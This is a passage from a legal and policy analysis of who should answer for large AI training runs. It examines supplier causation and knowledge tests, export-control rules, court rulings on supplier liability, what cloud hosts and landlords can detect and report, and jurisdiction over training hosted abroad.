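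The board could easily foresee the drilling, since the railway was meant to carry oil. But the Court held that a separate project breaks the chain of "proximate" causation (causation close enough to count in law) even if its effects are foreseeable, as Jenner & Block's *Supreme Court Limits Scope of NEPA’s Analysis* (2025) explains. A project's own indirect effects may still count, such as run-off that harms wildlife downstream. According to Pacific Legal Foundation's *Environmental law in the 2024-25 Supreme Court term*, the effects of another project may also count if it is "interrelated and close in time and place" and the two amount to a single project within the agency's authority.

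On this reasoning, a sale of chips to a general cloud provider would be a separate project from a later customer's training run. A hall that a builder designs around one developer's cluster, and that the developer uses as soon as it opens, looks much more like part of the run. A review law could sensibly draw the line between these cases, because the builder of such a hall has probably learned something about the training.

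The decision has critics. Legal Planet's *NEPA in the Supreme Court Part III* (2024), published before the ruling, noted that in ordinary injury law a foreseeable act by someone else generally doesn't end a defendant's liability, and saw no reason to require a closer causal link for a duty merely to study effects. The Regulatory Review's *A Missed Opportunity to Clarify NEPA Law* (2025) adds that if the board had rejected the railway, the owners of oil rights could have sued, because the Court would have found their losses "fairly traceable" to the rejection. A causal chain that didn't require a study would then have been enough to support a lawsuit. Both criticisms suggest that a phrase like "contributes to training" has no natural limit, so a legislature would be wise to list the roles it means to cover.

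The railway case is a problem for the view that only liability needs limits, because the Act imposes no liability for environmental damage. But the Court was protecting agencies from having to investigate other people's projects. Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision* traces the ruling to a 2004 case in which the Court held that an agency need not analyse effects it has no authority to prevent. Oracle would not need to investigate anything to report who rents its machines.

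### What counts as knowing

The definition of knowledge in American export law, quoted in full by Export Law Blog, includes positive knowledge that something exists or is substantially certain to happen, and awareness of a high probability of either. Officials can infer this awareness if a person consciously disregards known facts or wilfully avoids learning them. NYU Compliance & Enforcement describes high probability as an equal alternative to actual knowledge, so a sales manager who has never seen a customer's code can still "know" what the customer is training.

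The definition doesn't attach a number to "high". In 2004, the Commerce Department's export-control office proposed replacing "high probability" with "more likely than not" and adding a "reasonable person" standard, in *Revised “Knowledge” Definition, Revision of “Red Flags” Guidance and Safe Harbor*. The older wording is still in force. A reseller that thinks there is a 55% chance its customer is working for a Chinese intelligence agency would have had knowledge under the proposal, but today it could argue that 55% isn't a high probability. The proposal would also have put a reseller that never considered the question at greater risk of liability if a reasonable person would have seen the signs.

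It can also be unclear whose knowledge counts. Export Law Blog notes that the definition doesn't address when a company, as opposed to a person, knows something, or whether every employee's knowledge counts as the company's. A cloud provider's engineer who tunes the network for a customer may know that the customer is training a very large model, while the compliance office sees only an invoice. An AI statute could settle this by treating the knowledge of anyone who manages or services the account as the company's.

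### The American ban on "support"

The United States already applies a causation test to a small part of AI training. eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”* requires a "U.S. person" to have a licence to support nuclear explosives and missiles in certain countries, chemical or biological weapons anywhere, or military intelligence in China, Russia and several other countries. The term covers American citizens and permanent residents wherever they are, American companies, and anyone in the United States. Support includes any contract, service or employment, such as financing, storage, transport or negotiation, that "you know may assist or benefit" one of these uses.

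The causal link can be very loose, because the service only has to be one that may help. The rule is still narrow, because it covers a short list of uses and requires knowledge. Another part of the same regulation, on making advanced chips in China and certain other places, requires a closer link. It covers people who authorise a shipment, deliver it or service the equipment, and it exempts clerical work such as arranging shipment or preparing financial documents. The drafters accepted a looser link for nuclear weapons than for chip factories, and ordinary commercial AI training should surely be treated like the chip factories.

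In May 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) applied these and related rules to hosting AI training. All three activities on its list concern training for companies headquartered in China, Macau or certain other countries:

- supplying advanced chips to anyone, such as a foreign data-centre company, that will use them for this training;
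- switching chips that a data centre already has to this training;
- providing support or services, as a U.S. person, that may assist it.

An activity on the list may need a licence if the company or person knows that the model will serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The test therefore depends on the supplier knowing both who the training is for and what the model is for. For example, an American engineer at a Malaysian data centre might know that a Shanghai customer is training a model to recommend clothes. She needs no licence under this guidance unless she learns that the customer is building the model for a military intelligence agency. This leaves a large gap for commercial models, though the remote access rule now covers much of it for big clusters, because that rule depends on where the customer has its headquarters.

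The bureau also kept the power to add a foreign company to the Entity List for training models on behalf of a Chinese customer if those models could support these uses, even if the company lacked knowledge of them and committed no violation. That gives data-centre companies a reason to be careful even when they would not be liable under the knowledge test, but it also makes their legal position harder to predict.

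### What the Supreme Court has said about suppliers

The leading case on services offered to the general public is *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). After an Islamic State attack killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub in 2017, relatives of one victim sued Twitter, Google and Facebook under a statute that covers anyone who aids an act of terrorism by "knowingly providing substantial assistance". The companies knew the group used their platforms, but the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim because they had offered the group the same services as everyone else and had not consciously taken part in the attack.

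Justice Thomas, who wrote the opinion, left room for a different result if a company provides routine services in an unusual way or sells something so dangerous that supplying it to terrorists amounts to helping them. He cited a wartime case about a company that mailed morphine to a buyer in abnormally large amounts. A contract for 100,000 chips is very different from a Twitter account because the provider negotiates it individually and may design the network around the customer. The provider would therefore struggle to argue that it treated this customer like any other.

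The U.S. Supreme Court has since taken an even narrower view of suppliers' liability. In June 2025 it unanimously held that Mexico could not sue American gun makers for aiding illegal sales by dealers, because Mexico had not plausibly alleged that the makers took part in those sales. In 2026 the Court decided *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*, about an internet provider whose subscribers shared music illegally. Over about two years, Cox received 163,148 notices identifying the accounts. According to Sony, Cox terminated 32 subscribers for infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion.

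The Court reversed in March 2026. It held that a provider is liable for a customer's infringement only if it intended its service for that use, and not if it merely knew of the infringement. A provider shows that intent by encouraging infringement or offering a service tailored to it. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, writes that the majority seems to have rejected the older standard of "knowledge plus material contribution", which was very close to the causation test proposed for AI.

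Three months later, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026) dealt with a supplier accused of much more than selling a general service. Members of Falun Gong, a religious movement that the Chinese government persecutes, alleged that Cisco had designed a surveillance system to help the government find them. The majority held that courts cannot create new claims under the Alien Tort Statute of 1789, and that a 1991 law against anyone who "subjects" a person to torture does not cover those who help the torturer. It did not decide whether tailoring a system to persecution would have been enough to make Cisco liable.

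On the second holding, Justice Barrett wrote that to "subject" someone to torture means to cause them to undergo it, whereas aiding and abetting includes help from people one or more steps removed. A statute that put a duty on whoever "causes" a training run might therefore cover OpenAI but not Oracle. A legislature that wants suppliers to report should name them or use words such as "knowingly assists".

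### Paying for harm and telling the government

The distinction between liability and reporting applies to suppliers as it does to parent companies and lenders. Twitter, Cox and Cisco all faced claims for damages over other people's wrongs, and training a model is not normally a wrong. In *Cox* the Court observed that when Congress wants to impose liability for other people's wrongs, it ordinarily does so expressly. These rulings don't stop Congress from writing an express duty to report.

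US law already makes this distinction for banks. A bank that suspects a customer of laundering money must report the transaction, but the suspicion doesn't make the bank a launderer. The Commerce Department proposed a similar rule for cloud providers in January 2024. According to Fist, providers would have had 15 days to report any foreign customer's use of their service that they knew had resulted "or could result" in the training of a potentially dangerous model. This causal test was loose, but it would only have triggered a duty to report.

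Reporting can also do harm. The proposal called for information on training practices, and Fist doubts that a French AI laboratory would want its American cloud provider, often a direct competitor, to track its models. A supplier should therefore report only what it knows as a party to the contract, such as the customer's name, the number of chips and the length of the lease.

A provider that reports a suspicious run to the government also creates evidence that it knew about the run, and it may worry about being sued if it keeps supplying the machines. The simplest solution is for the statute to provide that a good-faith report is not an admission of responsibility for the model.

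### Two international models

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, base what a company should do about a harm on how closely it is involved. A company that causes the harm should stop. One that contributes to it should end its contribution and use its leverage (its ability to change what others do) to reduce any remaining harm. A company that does neither, but whose products or services are directly linked to the harm through a business relationship, should try to prevent or reduce the harm but need not remedy it.

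These categories could work for a training run even if nobody has been harmed. OpenAI would count as causing the run and would seek any approval the run needed. Oracle would count as contributing to the run, and would keep records and report the size of the cluster. Nvidia might count as directly linked to the run, and would only have to check its customers. These categories suit the companies in the Abilene chain better than a single threshold would, because no company has to answer questions far outside its knowledge.

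The boundaries between these categories are imprecise, however. In 2017 the UN human rights office advised that a bank directly linked to a client's abuses could come to be regarded as contributing to them if it knew about them and, over time, took no reasonable steps. That is sensible guidance under the Guiding Principles, which are not binding, but a company facing a daily fine would want to know the date on which it went from being "directly linked" to "contributing".

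The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996 and has not entered into force, is much stricter. A state must not carry out a nuclear explosion, must prevent one anywhere under its jurisdiction or control, and must refrain "from causing, encouraging, or in any way participating in" one. These verbs describe different degrees of involvement but carry the same duty. "Encouraging" could cover a government that promised money for another country's test without supplying any equipment.

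Wording this broad works because the treaty bans the explosion itself, so nobody needs to distinguish good participation from bad. The treaty also binds states, which can write more precise rules for their own companies. Similar wording would suit an agreement to forbid training runs above a certain size. In a system that allows most training and only reviews it, a duty on everyone who participates "in any way" would again cover ASML's mirror supplier.

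### Does a knowledge test reward ignorance?

If the duty falls only on suppliers that know about a training run, suppliers have a reason not to ask. A cloud provider might remove questions about training from its sales forms, or sell through resellers so that it never deals with the final customer. A provider that took care to ask would then have more duties than one that didn't.

Export law deals with the crudest version of this by treating wilful avoidance of the facts as evidence of knowledge. The May 2025 policy statement also warns exporters not to "self-blind". But an official still has to prove that a company avoided the facts on purpose, which is difficult if the company never routinely asked.

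Red flags make this easier because a company knows in advance which facts should prompt questions. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance* describes one from May 2025, under which exporters should look more closely at data centres able to run 10 megawatts or more of servers with advanced chips. Ten megawatts can power roughly 7,000 H100s and their cooling. A supplier can check a building's electrical capacity without seeing the customer's code.

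Mondaq's *US Export Controls on AI Diffusion Officially Paused* goes further and argues that the guidance itself gives exporters "knowledge" that can trigger licensing requirements. This seems too strong, because the guidance warns exporters that Chinese customers may train models for military purposes but can't identify which ones will. It does make it harder for an exporter that has seen a red flag to claim it didn't understand it.

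Presumptions are a firmer answer, because they make the company produce the evidence. In other guidance issued that May, Commerce warned of a high probability that certain Chinese chips had been made with American technology, as Crowell & Moring report. According to Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement*, a data-centre company would have to stop using such chips to comply until it confirmed that the bureau had authorised them. The chip-factory rules are stricter still. For some equipment, an American needs a licence if they know it will go to a Chinese chip factory but don't know whether the factory makes advanced chips. The remote access rule also presumes knowledge in some cases.

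For AI training, a presumption of knowledge could depend on the size and length of a lease. Fist notes that a customer with 20,000 H100s on a fast network is probably not using them to host a blog. At 40% utilisation, those chips would take about 145 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. The law could therefore presume that a provider leasing out that many chips for six months knows of a large training run, unless the provider has credible evidence of another use. A one-month lease of the same chips would yield only about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the presumption would not apply.

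Some of these presumptions will be wrong, since a customer may rent a big cluster to run finished models. If the duty is only to report, a wrong presumption does little harm because the provider can explain the customer's actual use in a short notice. But if the presumption leads to a ban, the customer loses its machines, and cautious providers may start refusing anyone whose business they can't easily explain.

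## What cloud providers and data-centre operators can see, report and stop

It is fair to presume that a host knows about a large training run only if it could have found out. Supporters and opponents of duties on hosts both describe hosts accurately, but they are describing different companies. Supporters point to the detailed records that cloud providers already keep. Opponents reply that customers encrypt their work, and that a company renting out servers or floor space may have little idea what the machines are computing.

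### Four kinds of host

A full-service cloud provider operates the machines, the network between them and the software that shares them among customers. A bare-metal provider rents out whole servers and lets the customer install its own operating system. A reseller buys capacity from one of these companies and sells it on. A landlord supplies space, power and cooling to a tenant that brings its own machines.

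| Host | Billing records | Network | Power and chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-service cloud | Customer, type and number of chips, hours | Traffic between machines and to the internet | Power draw, and often how hard each chip is working |
| Bare-metal provider | The same | Traffic through the switches it runs | Power draw of each server; chip readings only if the customer's software passes them on |
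| Reseller | Final customer and what it bought | Usually nothing | Usually nothing |
| Landlord | Tenant, floor space and electricity | Perhaps the lines entering the building | Total draw of a hall |

Full-service providers collect this information to bill customers, fix faults and catch fraud. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers and learned that such companies often also study network and chip data to make customers' jobs run better. A large training run should stand out in this data if nobody disguises it. Tens of thousands of chips work at a fairly steady rate for weeks, exchange data in regular patterns and send little to the internet, whereas a model answering the public's questions sends out replies all day.

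The provider can be surer about what computing power a customer used than about who the customer is. A customer can give a false name or address, but Heim and colleagues consider it very hard or impossible to alter the record of which chips the customer rented and for how long.

A bare-metal provider has the same billing records but less reliable data on what the chips are doing. That data comes through software on the server, which the customer controls, so the customer could turn the reporting off or fake it. The provider can still monitor its own network switches and, on most servers, read the power draw through a separate management controller.

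A reseller and the company that operates its machines each have only part of the information needed for a complete report, so neither can file one unless the law requires one of them to share its part with the other.

A landlord can estimate only the maximum amount of computing a tenant could be doing. A hall that draws a steady 100 megawatts could hold about 70,000 H100s, which at 40% utilisation would take about 41 days to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Newer chips do more work per watt, so they could finish much sooner. The tenant might instead be serving chatbot users or simulating the weather.

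### What encryption hides

Amazon, Microsoft and Google all let cloud customers encrypt their data, according to *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), a law-journal note on the constitutional limits of monitoring compute. Amazon and Microsoft also let customers keep the encryption keys to themselves. All three companies offer confidential computing, which processes data inside a sealed part of the hardware that the provider's own staff can't read. Amazon's technicians, for example, can maintain these machines only through a narrow set of commands, none of which gives access to customer data.

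Encryption can hide the training data, code and weights from a provider, but the provider can still see the bill, the electricity use, and the volume and timing of network traffic. It could know that a customer used 50,000 chips for two months without knowing whether the model translates documents or designs toxins. The opponents are right that the host of an encrypted run can't supply facts about the model's dangerous capabilities.

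Confidential computing might eventually also help regulators. The hardware could certify that a customer ran a particular safety test, or left a particular dataset out of training, without revealing anything else. Heim and colleagues thought in 2024 that this still needed validation in working data centres.

### What a provider can work out from the bill

Providers charge by the chip-hour, and *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) points out that chip-hours can be converted into total operations. A customer that has rented fewer than about 28 million H100-hours can't have reached 10²⁶ FLOP on those machines with 16-bit numbers, even at 100% utilisation, though it may have trained elsewhere too. At 40% utilisation, a 10²⁶ FLOP run takes about 70 million hours. Both figures halve for training on 8-bit numbers, which the chip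 handles about twice as fast.

With this sum, a provider can clear nearly every customer without looking at their work. It can't show that a customer above the threshold trained one large model, because the same hours could have gone into ten smaller models or into serving users. To find out which, the provider has to ask the customer or study the workload.

### Experiments on recognising training

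The best-known result, 95% accuracy in work on a supercomputer at MIT, seems to measure how well software can tell one neural network from another. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022) describes jobs labelled by the neural network they used, in 26 classes. Telling these apart would be of little use to an official who wants to know whether anyone is training at all. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, instead cites the 95% as accuracy in identifying AI training.

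Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether software could detect AI training from nine readings that Nvidia chips report about themselves, such as power draw, temperature and memory use. They took these readings once a second during 1,404 runs across nine chip models. The runs included ordinary training, AI models answering queries, scientific computing and cryptocurrency mining. The software they trained on these readings was right 98.2% of the time. It caught 98.9% of the training runs and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others.

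They then tried to beat the software, devising 20 families of disguise over five rounds and retraining it to recognise them. To simulate a new disguise, they left one family out of the training data and tested the software on that family. Average accuracy was 95.2%, or 92.2% once they included attacks designed around the software's known weaknesses. Against the hardest disguise, accuracy fell to 43%.

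A customer that controls a server can tamper with its readings. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by clamping a probe to the cables that power a single Nvidia H200. They recorded 930 five-second traces of 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. Their software distinguished training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for AI models that were new to it.

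The method works because training, unlike inference, repeatedly updates the model's weights. After calculating how each weight should change, the chip spends much of the update moving data in and out of memory, so its power draw dips briefly each time.

Gargiulo and Kulp also tried four ways of disguising training, in another 680 traces. When they tested the software on a disguise that was new to it, it still detected at least 99% of the training for three of the four. The fourth disguise mixed ordinary inference with small updates to a limited set of added weights, and the software detected between 48% and 88% of that training. An extra rule based on the power dip raised this to at least 98%, but this is weaker evidence because they designed the rule with that disguise in mind.

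The disguise that was hardest to detect in both experiments was of this fourth kind, which suits fine-tuning much better than training a large model from scratch. Gargiulo and Kulp also found that their disguises cut training speed by between 28% and 69%, so a 30-day run would take between about 42 and 97 days. A developer racing its competitors would badly want to avoid that delay, but a government hiding a weapons programme might accept it.

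Both experiments were far smaller than a frontier run. Rahman and Tajdari used machines with at most eight chips, and Gargiulo and Kulp used one chip. A large run may well be easier to recognise, because it also leaves a pattern in the network, but the 98% accuracy can't be assumed to hold for a cluster of 100,000 chips.

### Which hosts could use these methods

A full-service cloud could use the chip readings now, since its customers don't control the software that collects them. A bare-metal provider could not fully trust the readings. Rahman and Tajdari say that when the suspect controls the whole machine, their results depend on hardware that prevents tampering with the readings. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) explores another approach for machines that nobody can trust, inferring how busy a chip is from the time it takes to compute and to reach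 its memory.

A bare-metal provider could also fit power probes to its own servers. A landlord would have to open the tenant's machines to do the same. Its ordinary meter measures the combined power of thousands of chips and is far too slow to record a dip lasting a fraction of a second. In April 2026 Ansari judged that power data alone could not distinguish AI training from other heavy computing. The September experiment weakened that judgement for a single chip but not for a building.

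Even a low error rate produces many false flags in a large cloud. Suppose a provider checks 10,000 jobs, of which 100 are training. At Rahman and Tajdari's rates, the software would flag 99 of the 100 and about 300 of the others, so three flags in four would be wrong. Heim and colleagues worried that even a 5% error rate might be too high when flagged jobs are reported to a regulator.

The provider can avoid most of these false alarms by first checking billing records for customers who rented enough chip-hours for a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, then running the software only on those customers. If there were only 20 of them and ten were training, the software would probably not wrongly flag any of the other ten.

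### The case for providers as intermediaries

Heim and colleagues want providers to secure models against theft, keep records of computing use, verify what customers say about their work, and enforce the rules by withdrawing access to machines. Airlines already do something similar when they check passengers' identities, keep records and refuse boarding. This appeals to governments because they can supervise a few large hosts more easily than every company that might rent from them.

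Providers do some of the four jobs better than others. Record-keeping is easy because most of the records already exist. Security is harder, and Heim and colleagues think good commercial practice stops opportunists but almost certainly not state-backed hackers. Providers can verify only the size and general type of a computing workload.

Under one proposal for verification, providers would first list the few hardware set-ups capable of training a frontier model. Any customer that wants one would have to prove its identity and declare what it plans to do. The provider would compare the declaration with its own data and ask questions if the two didn't match. This is more convincing than relying on software alone, because the customer commits to an account that officials can later check.

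Providers may not want to find anything, because many own part of a developer or depend on one for revenue, and some are developers themselves. Heim and colleagues warn that such companies have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports. They suggest protecting whistleblowers and, in the longer term, requiring enough independence between providers and their customers. Until then, a government should be wary of treating Oracle's data on OpenAI as independent evidence, because Oracle has a lot to lose if OpenAI's training runs stop.

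### Stopping a run

A cloud provider can close an account, stop a job or reduce the number of chips a customer has. Egan and Heim see this as an advantage over chip export controls, because the United States can't recall a chip once it has gone abroad, while a provider can end remote access at any time. But developers save copies of a partly trained model during training, so a customer that has kept a copy outside the provider's machines can resume the run elsewhere.

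The other hosts have cruder powers. A bare-metal provider can turn off the servers. A reseller can cancel the contract but may need the operator to carry out the cancellation. A landlord can cut the electricity, but that would also stop everything else the tenant was running in the hall. Whether or not these powers count as control, a government that wants to halt one training run would do better to contact the cloud provider than the landlord.

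Heim and colleagues also suggest a gentler use of the same power, in which a provider could refuse to supply enough compute for a very large run until the customer proved that it had notified the government. The provider would need to check only one document and not inspect the training, so even a reseller could do it. This is probably the best use of a host's position, because it relies on the contract, which every host knows about.

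### Privacy and compelled speech

Lu objects to what the government might make providers look at. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches by the government, and a private company can become the government's agent if it searches mainly on the government's behalf. Internet companies must report child abuse images when they find them, but several appeals courts have held that this duty doesn't turn a company's voluntary scanning into a government search. A law that required companies to scan would be harder to defend.

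The protection also depends on the kind of information. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court held that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in the numbers they dial, because they share those numbers with the telephone company. Lu expects courts to treat purchases of computing power and usage logs the same way. Encrypted training data is different, since the customer has deliberately hidden it. The law here is unsettled, and Lu acknowledges the legal scholar Orin Kerr's argument that encryption can't create an expectation of privacy.

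Providers could object to reporting requirements under the First Amendment, which limits laws that force people to speak. But courts fairly readily uphold laws that make companies disclose facts that are uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome to provide. Lu thinks courts would uphold a requirement to report a customer's name, its payment details, and the time and size of a training run. They might not uphold a requirement to judge whether a model could help criminals, because that judgement is partly an opinion.

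Lu's boldest claim is that making a provider write software to break its own encryption would probably be unconstitutional compelled speech. Apple made a similar argument in 2016, when the FBI wanted help to open a gunman's iPhone, but the FBI unlocked it another way and the courts never settled the question. Courts have often treated code as speech, though many distinguish code that expresses ideas from code that only performs a function. The claim is arguable, but a sensible review law would not need to raise the question.

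Workload recognition falls between Lu's easy and hard cases. The software reads temperature and power but never opens a file, so it resembles a usage log. But a law requiring providers to run it would make them monitor their customers for the government's benefit. Very detailed measurements can also reveal more than the type of job. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used physical signals from chips to recover a neural network's design and weights, which is alarming if the provider competes with its customer.

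A presumption based on the size of a lease avoids most of this, because the provider would report only what is in its contract.

### What the cloud industry says

The large providers' public promises support Lu's account. Amazon says it doesn't use customer content without consent and discloses it only when the law requires. Microsoft says it builds no back doors and gives no government its encryption keys. These promises also help attract customers, so a provider has a commercial reason to oppose any duty that would force it to break them.

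Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called in 2023 for checks on AI customers like those banks run on theirs, and Egan and Heim built on the idea. The strongest objections have been to checking all foreign cloud customers, however little computing they use. The National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, a group of industry executives that advises the president, criticised that plan in 2023. Heim and colleagues summarise the complaints: the checks would do little to stop hackers, reduce privacy and make American providers less competitive.

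Customers can also defeat identity checks with stolen documents, shell companies or accounts bought from someone who has already passed. Lu cites a 2021 letter on the problem from the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group. These criticisms are fair for a rule that covers millions of small accounts, but weaker for the few customers that rent tens of thousands of chips. A provider can investigate each of those customers, and a customer spending hundreds of millions of dollars finds it harder to pose as somebody else.

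### Four American attempts

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 came closest to imposing a general duty on hosts. It directed the Commerce Department to require anyone who would "acquire, develop, or possess" a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. Until the department set its own definition, the duty covered clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations a second whose machines were linked at more than 100 gigabits a second.

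The order's threshold was equivalent to about 100,000 H100s if one counts 16-bit operations, or about 50,000 if one counts 8-bit operations, and the order did not say which to count. The threshold was high on either count. On the 16-bit count, the duty would not have covered a cluster of 60,000 H100s, although at 40% utilisation such a cluster could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 48 days. Heim and colleagues accepted that the order would miss some clusters capable of frontier training but thought it would still identify the most important companies.

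Another part of the order dealt with foreign customers, and the January 2024 proposal to carry it out would have required reports on their training runs. The proposal would also have required American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of every foreign customer. The reports would have covered only models that could assist malicious cyber activity, and each would have given the customer's name, address, source of payment, and email and internet addresses. Lu notes that providers would have had to report the runs they knew about but not look for others.

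In September 2024 the department proposed quarterly reports from American companies that were training a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, or that acquired, developed or came into possession of a cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second. The proposal raised the network-speed threshold for clusters to 300 gigabits a second. The reports would cover plans for the next six months as well as current activity.

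California's vetoed SB 1047 would have placed duties on operators of computing clusters, which it defined much as the executive order had. If a customer used enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill, the operator would have had to record who the customer was and why it wanted the machines, and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. The operator would also have had to keep records for seven years, available to the attorney general on request, and be able to promptly shut down everything the customer was using to train or run its models.

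| Attempt | Who owed the duty | Closest test | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, clusters | Whoever acquires, develops or possesses one | Potential control | Revoked in January 2025 |
| January 2024 proposal | American cloud providers and their foreign resellers | Causation, with knowledge for reports on training | Still a draft when Lu wrote in autumn 2025 |
| September 2024 proposal | Developers, and companies with clusters | Actual control for training; potential control for clusters | Not final when Trump revoked the order |
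| SB 1047, clusters | Operator of the cluster | Causation, without a need for knowledge | Vetoed in September 2024 |

The possession duty fits the four tests badly. It resembles potential control because it applies whether or not anyone uses the cluster for training, but a company that has leased out its chips may possess them without being able to direct how they are used. The revocation left the September proposal without the order it was meant to carry out. But the January proposal also rested on an order that Trump signed in January 2021, so an administration that wanted to revive that proposal's identity checks would not have to start again.

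SB 1047 handled deliberate ignorance better than the federal proposals, because operators had to ask about training once a customer used enough computing power. Imposing its shutdown duty on every operator was harder to justify, because switching off a model that hospitals or banks were using could do serious damage, and operators could not always tell one job from another. SB 53, which California passed a year later, put no similar duties on operators.

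### Reporting capacity or reporting use

To meet a duty to report capacity, the owner of the chips needs an inventory of what machines exist, who has them and where, which it must have anyway for its accounts and insurers. A duty to report use covers what the machines are doing, which may change every week and which the owner can learn only through the customer's cooperation or some form of monitoring.

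Officials can also check a capacity report fairly easily by visiting the site, comparing the number of chips with the manufacturer's sales, and asking the electricity company how much power the site draws. The report contains nothing about a customer's model, so the constitutional objections hardly apply. The government can also get the report before any training starts, in time to ask who the first customer will be.

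A capacity report reveals little about training. A cluster of 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation performs about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations a year, enough for twelve training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. If the developers using it reported three such runs, more than three-quarters of the year's computing would be unexplained. Most of the remainder might have gone into serving customers, or the developers might have hidden several more runs. The capacity report would give officials a reason to ask, but they would need other evidence to find out which had happened.

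This matters less if the government also cares about what happens after training. In a second paper, *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) argues that models increasingly gain ability from computing power used while they are in operation. A use report limited to training would miss that computing power, whereas a capacity report covers the machines whatever they are used for.

A system that reviews individual training runs still needs reports on use, but hosts should not have to write most of them, because the developer knows what it trained. The host can report how many chips each very large customer had and for how long, which gives officials a figure to compare with the developer's. For example, a developer might report a run of 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a quarter when its providers billed it for 400 million H100-hours, which is about 5.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 40% utilisation. Officials could then ask how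 it used the rest.

### Should a landlord report a tenant's cluster?

The executive order's wording could have covered three companies at a site like Abilene. Oracle possesses the chips. Crusoe arguably developed the cluster, or at least the buildings around it, and OpenAI might have acquired the cluster by renting it. If all three filed, careless officials could count one cluster three times. The other risk, again, is that each company would leave the filing to the others.

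The owner of the chips should file the main report, because it knows how many there are and what type. If a financing vehicle owns them, their operator could file on its behalf. Lancium, which owns the Abilene campus, would have to ask its tenants for nearly everything in such a report and could not check their answers.

A landlord can still usefully report its tenant's name and how much power it supplies. According to Heim and colleagues, European rules already require owners and operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report their energy performance, including installed power and data traffic. Those rules serve environmental aims and apply to sites with only a few hundred H100s, so similar reporting would be a trivial burden for a company building for a frontier developer.

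The landlord's notice is a modest cross-check if the tenant has filed properly, but it is much more useful when the tenant has filed nothing, because a large cluster needs a building and a power supply even if its owner encrypts everything. A 10-megawatt hall of H100s would need more than a year to reach 10²⁶ FLOP at 40% utilisation, so a reporting duty aimed at runs of that size could start at 50 megawatts and exempt ordinary landlords, provided officials lowered the threshold as chips became more efficient. A landlord that accurately reported the power and the tenant's name should face no penalty for not discovering what the tenant was training.

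## Who answers for a training run hosted abroad

A government can usually make a data-centre operator in its own territory hand over a list of chips or the name of a tenant. It can compel an operator in another country to do so only if its law has some connection with the training run. The four possible connections are the developer's home country, the location of the machines, the origin of the chips, and the market where the developer sells the model.

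### Four claims to the same run

Suppose a developer in Shanghai rents 5,000 H100s from a Singaporean company whose machines are in Malaysia, then offers the finished model to customers in France. China could regulate the developer, Malaysia the data centre, the United States the chips and the European Union the sale.

The developer's home government has the simplest claim, because it can fine the company and question its managers wherever the machines are. This fits the actual-control test. California's SB 53, for example, defines a frontier developer by who trained the model and doesn't mention where the machines are. But the home government's claim does little to help a foreign government that fears the developer.

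The host country can inspect the building and cut off the power. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their imports of AI chips and their power use, according to The Vanguard USA. A host can easily obtain this kind of capacity report, and it would cover developers of every nationality. But a host country may want the investment more than the information, and may not care much about a model that people will use elsewhere.

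The United States bases its claim on the origin of the chips. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, but American export rules cover them because their production depends on American technology. The rules still apply to chips inside a foreign server, according to National Law Review. The January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule, which governed exports of model weights, also covered models trained abroad on controlled American chips, according to Wiley Rein. That rule is gone, so the American claim now covers the use of the machines but not the weights they produce.

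The EU AI Act applies to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is established. Most providers from outside the Union must first appoint a representative inside it. A provider must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching 10²⁵ FLOP, or of learning that it will, so a developer that already plans to sell in Europe may have to give notice before training ends. The Commission can fine the developer or order the model off the market without knowing where the cluster is or who made the chips.

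In the example, European law is the only foreign law of the three that would make the Shanghai developer itself answer. It works because the developer wants European customers. If a developer never sells its models in Europe, a government has to regulate them through the machines or the chips.

### What the remote access rule requires

The United States has chosen to regulate training runs hosted abroad through the chips they use. Its remote access rule, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced American chips but could apparently rent time on them in other countries, and the Commerce Department wanted to stop them from getting round its controls this way.

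The main clause requires a licence to ship advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a data centre abroad if the shipper knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to or for companies from listed countries. It applies to exports from the United States, re-exports between foreign countries, and transfers within a foreign country. A company is from a listed country if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in one of 22 countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. The department decides applications case by case.

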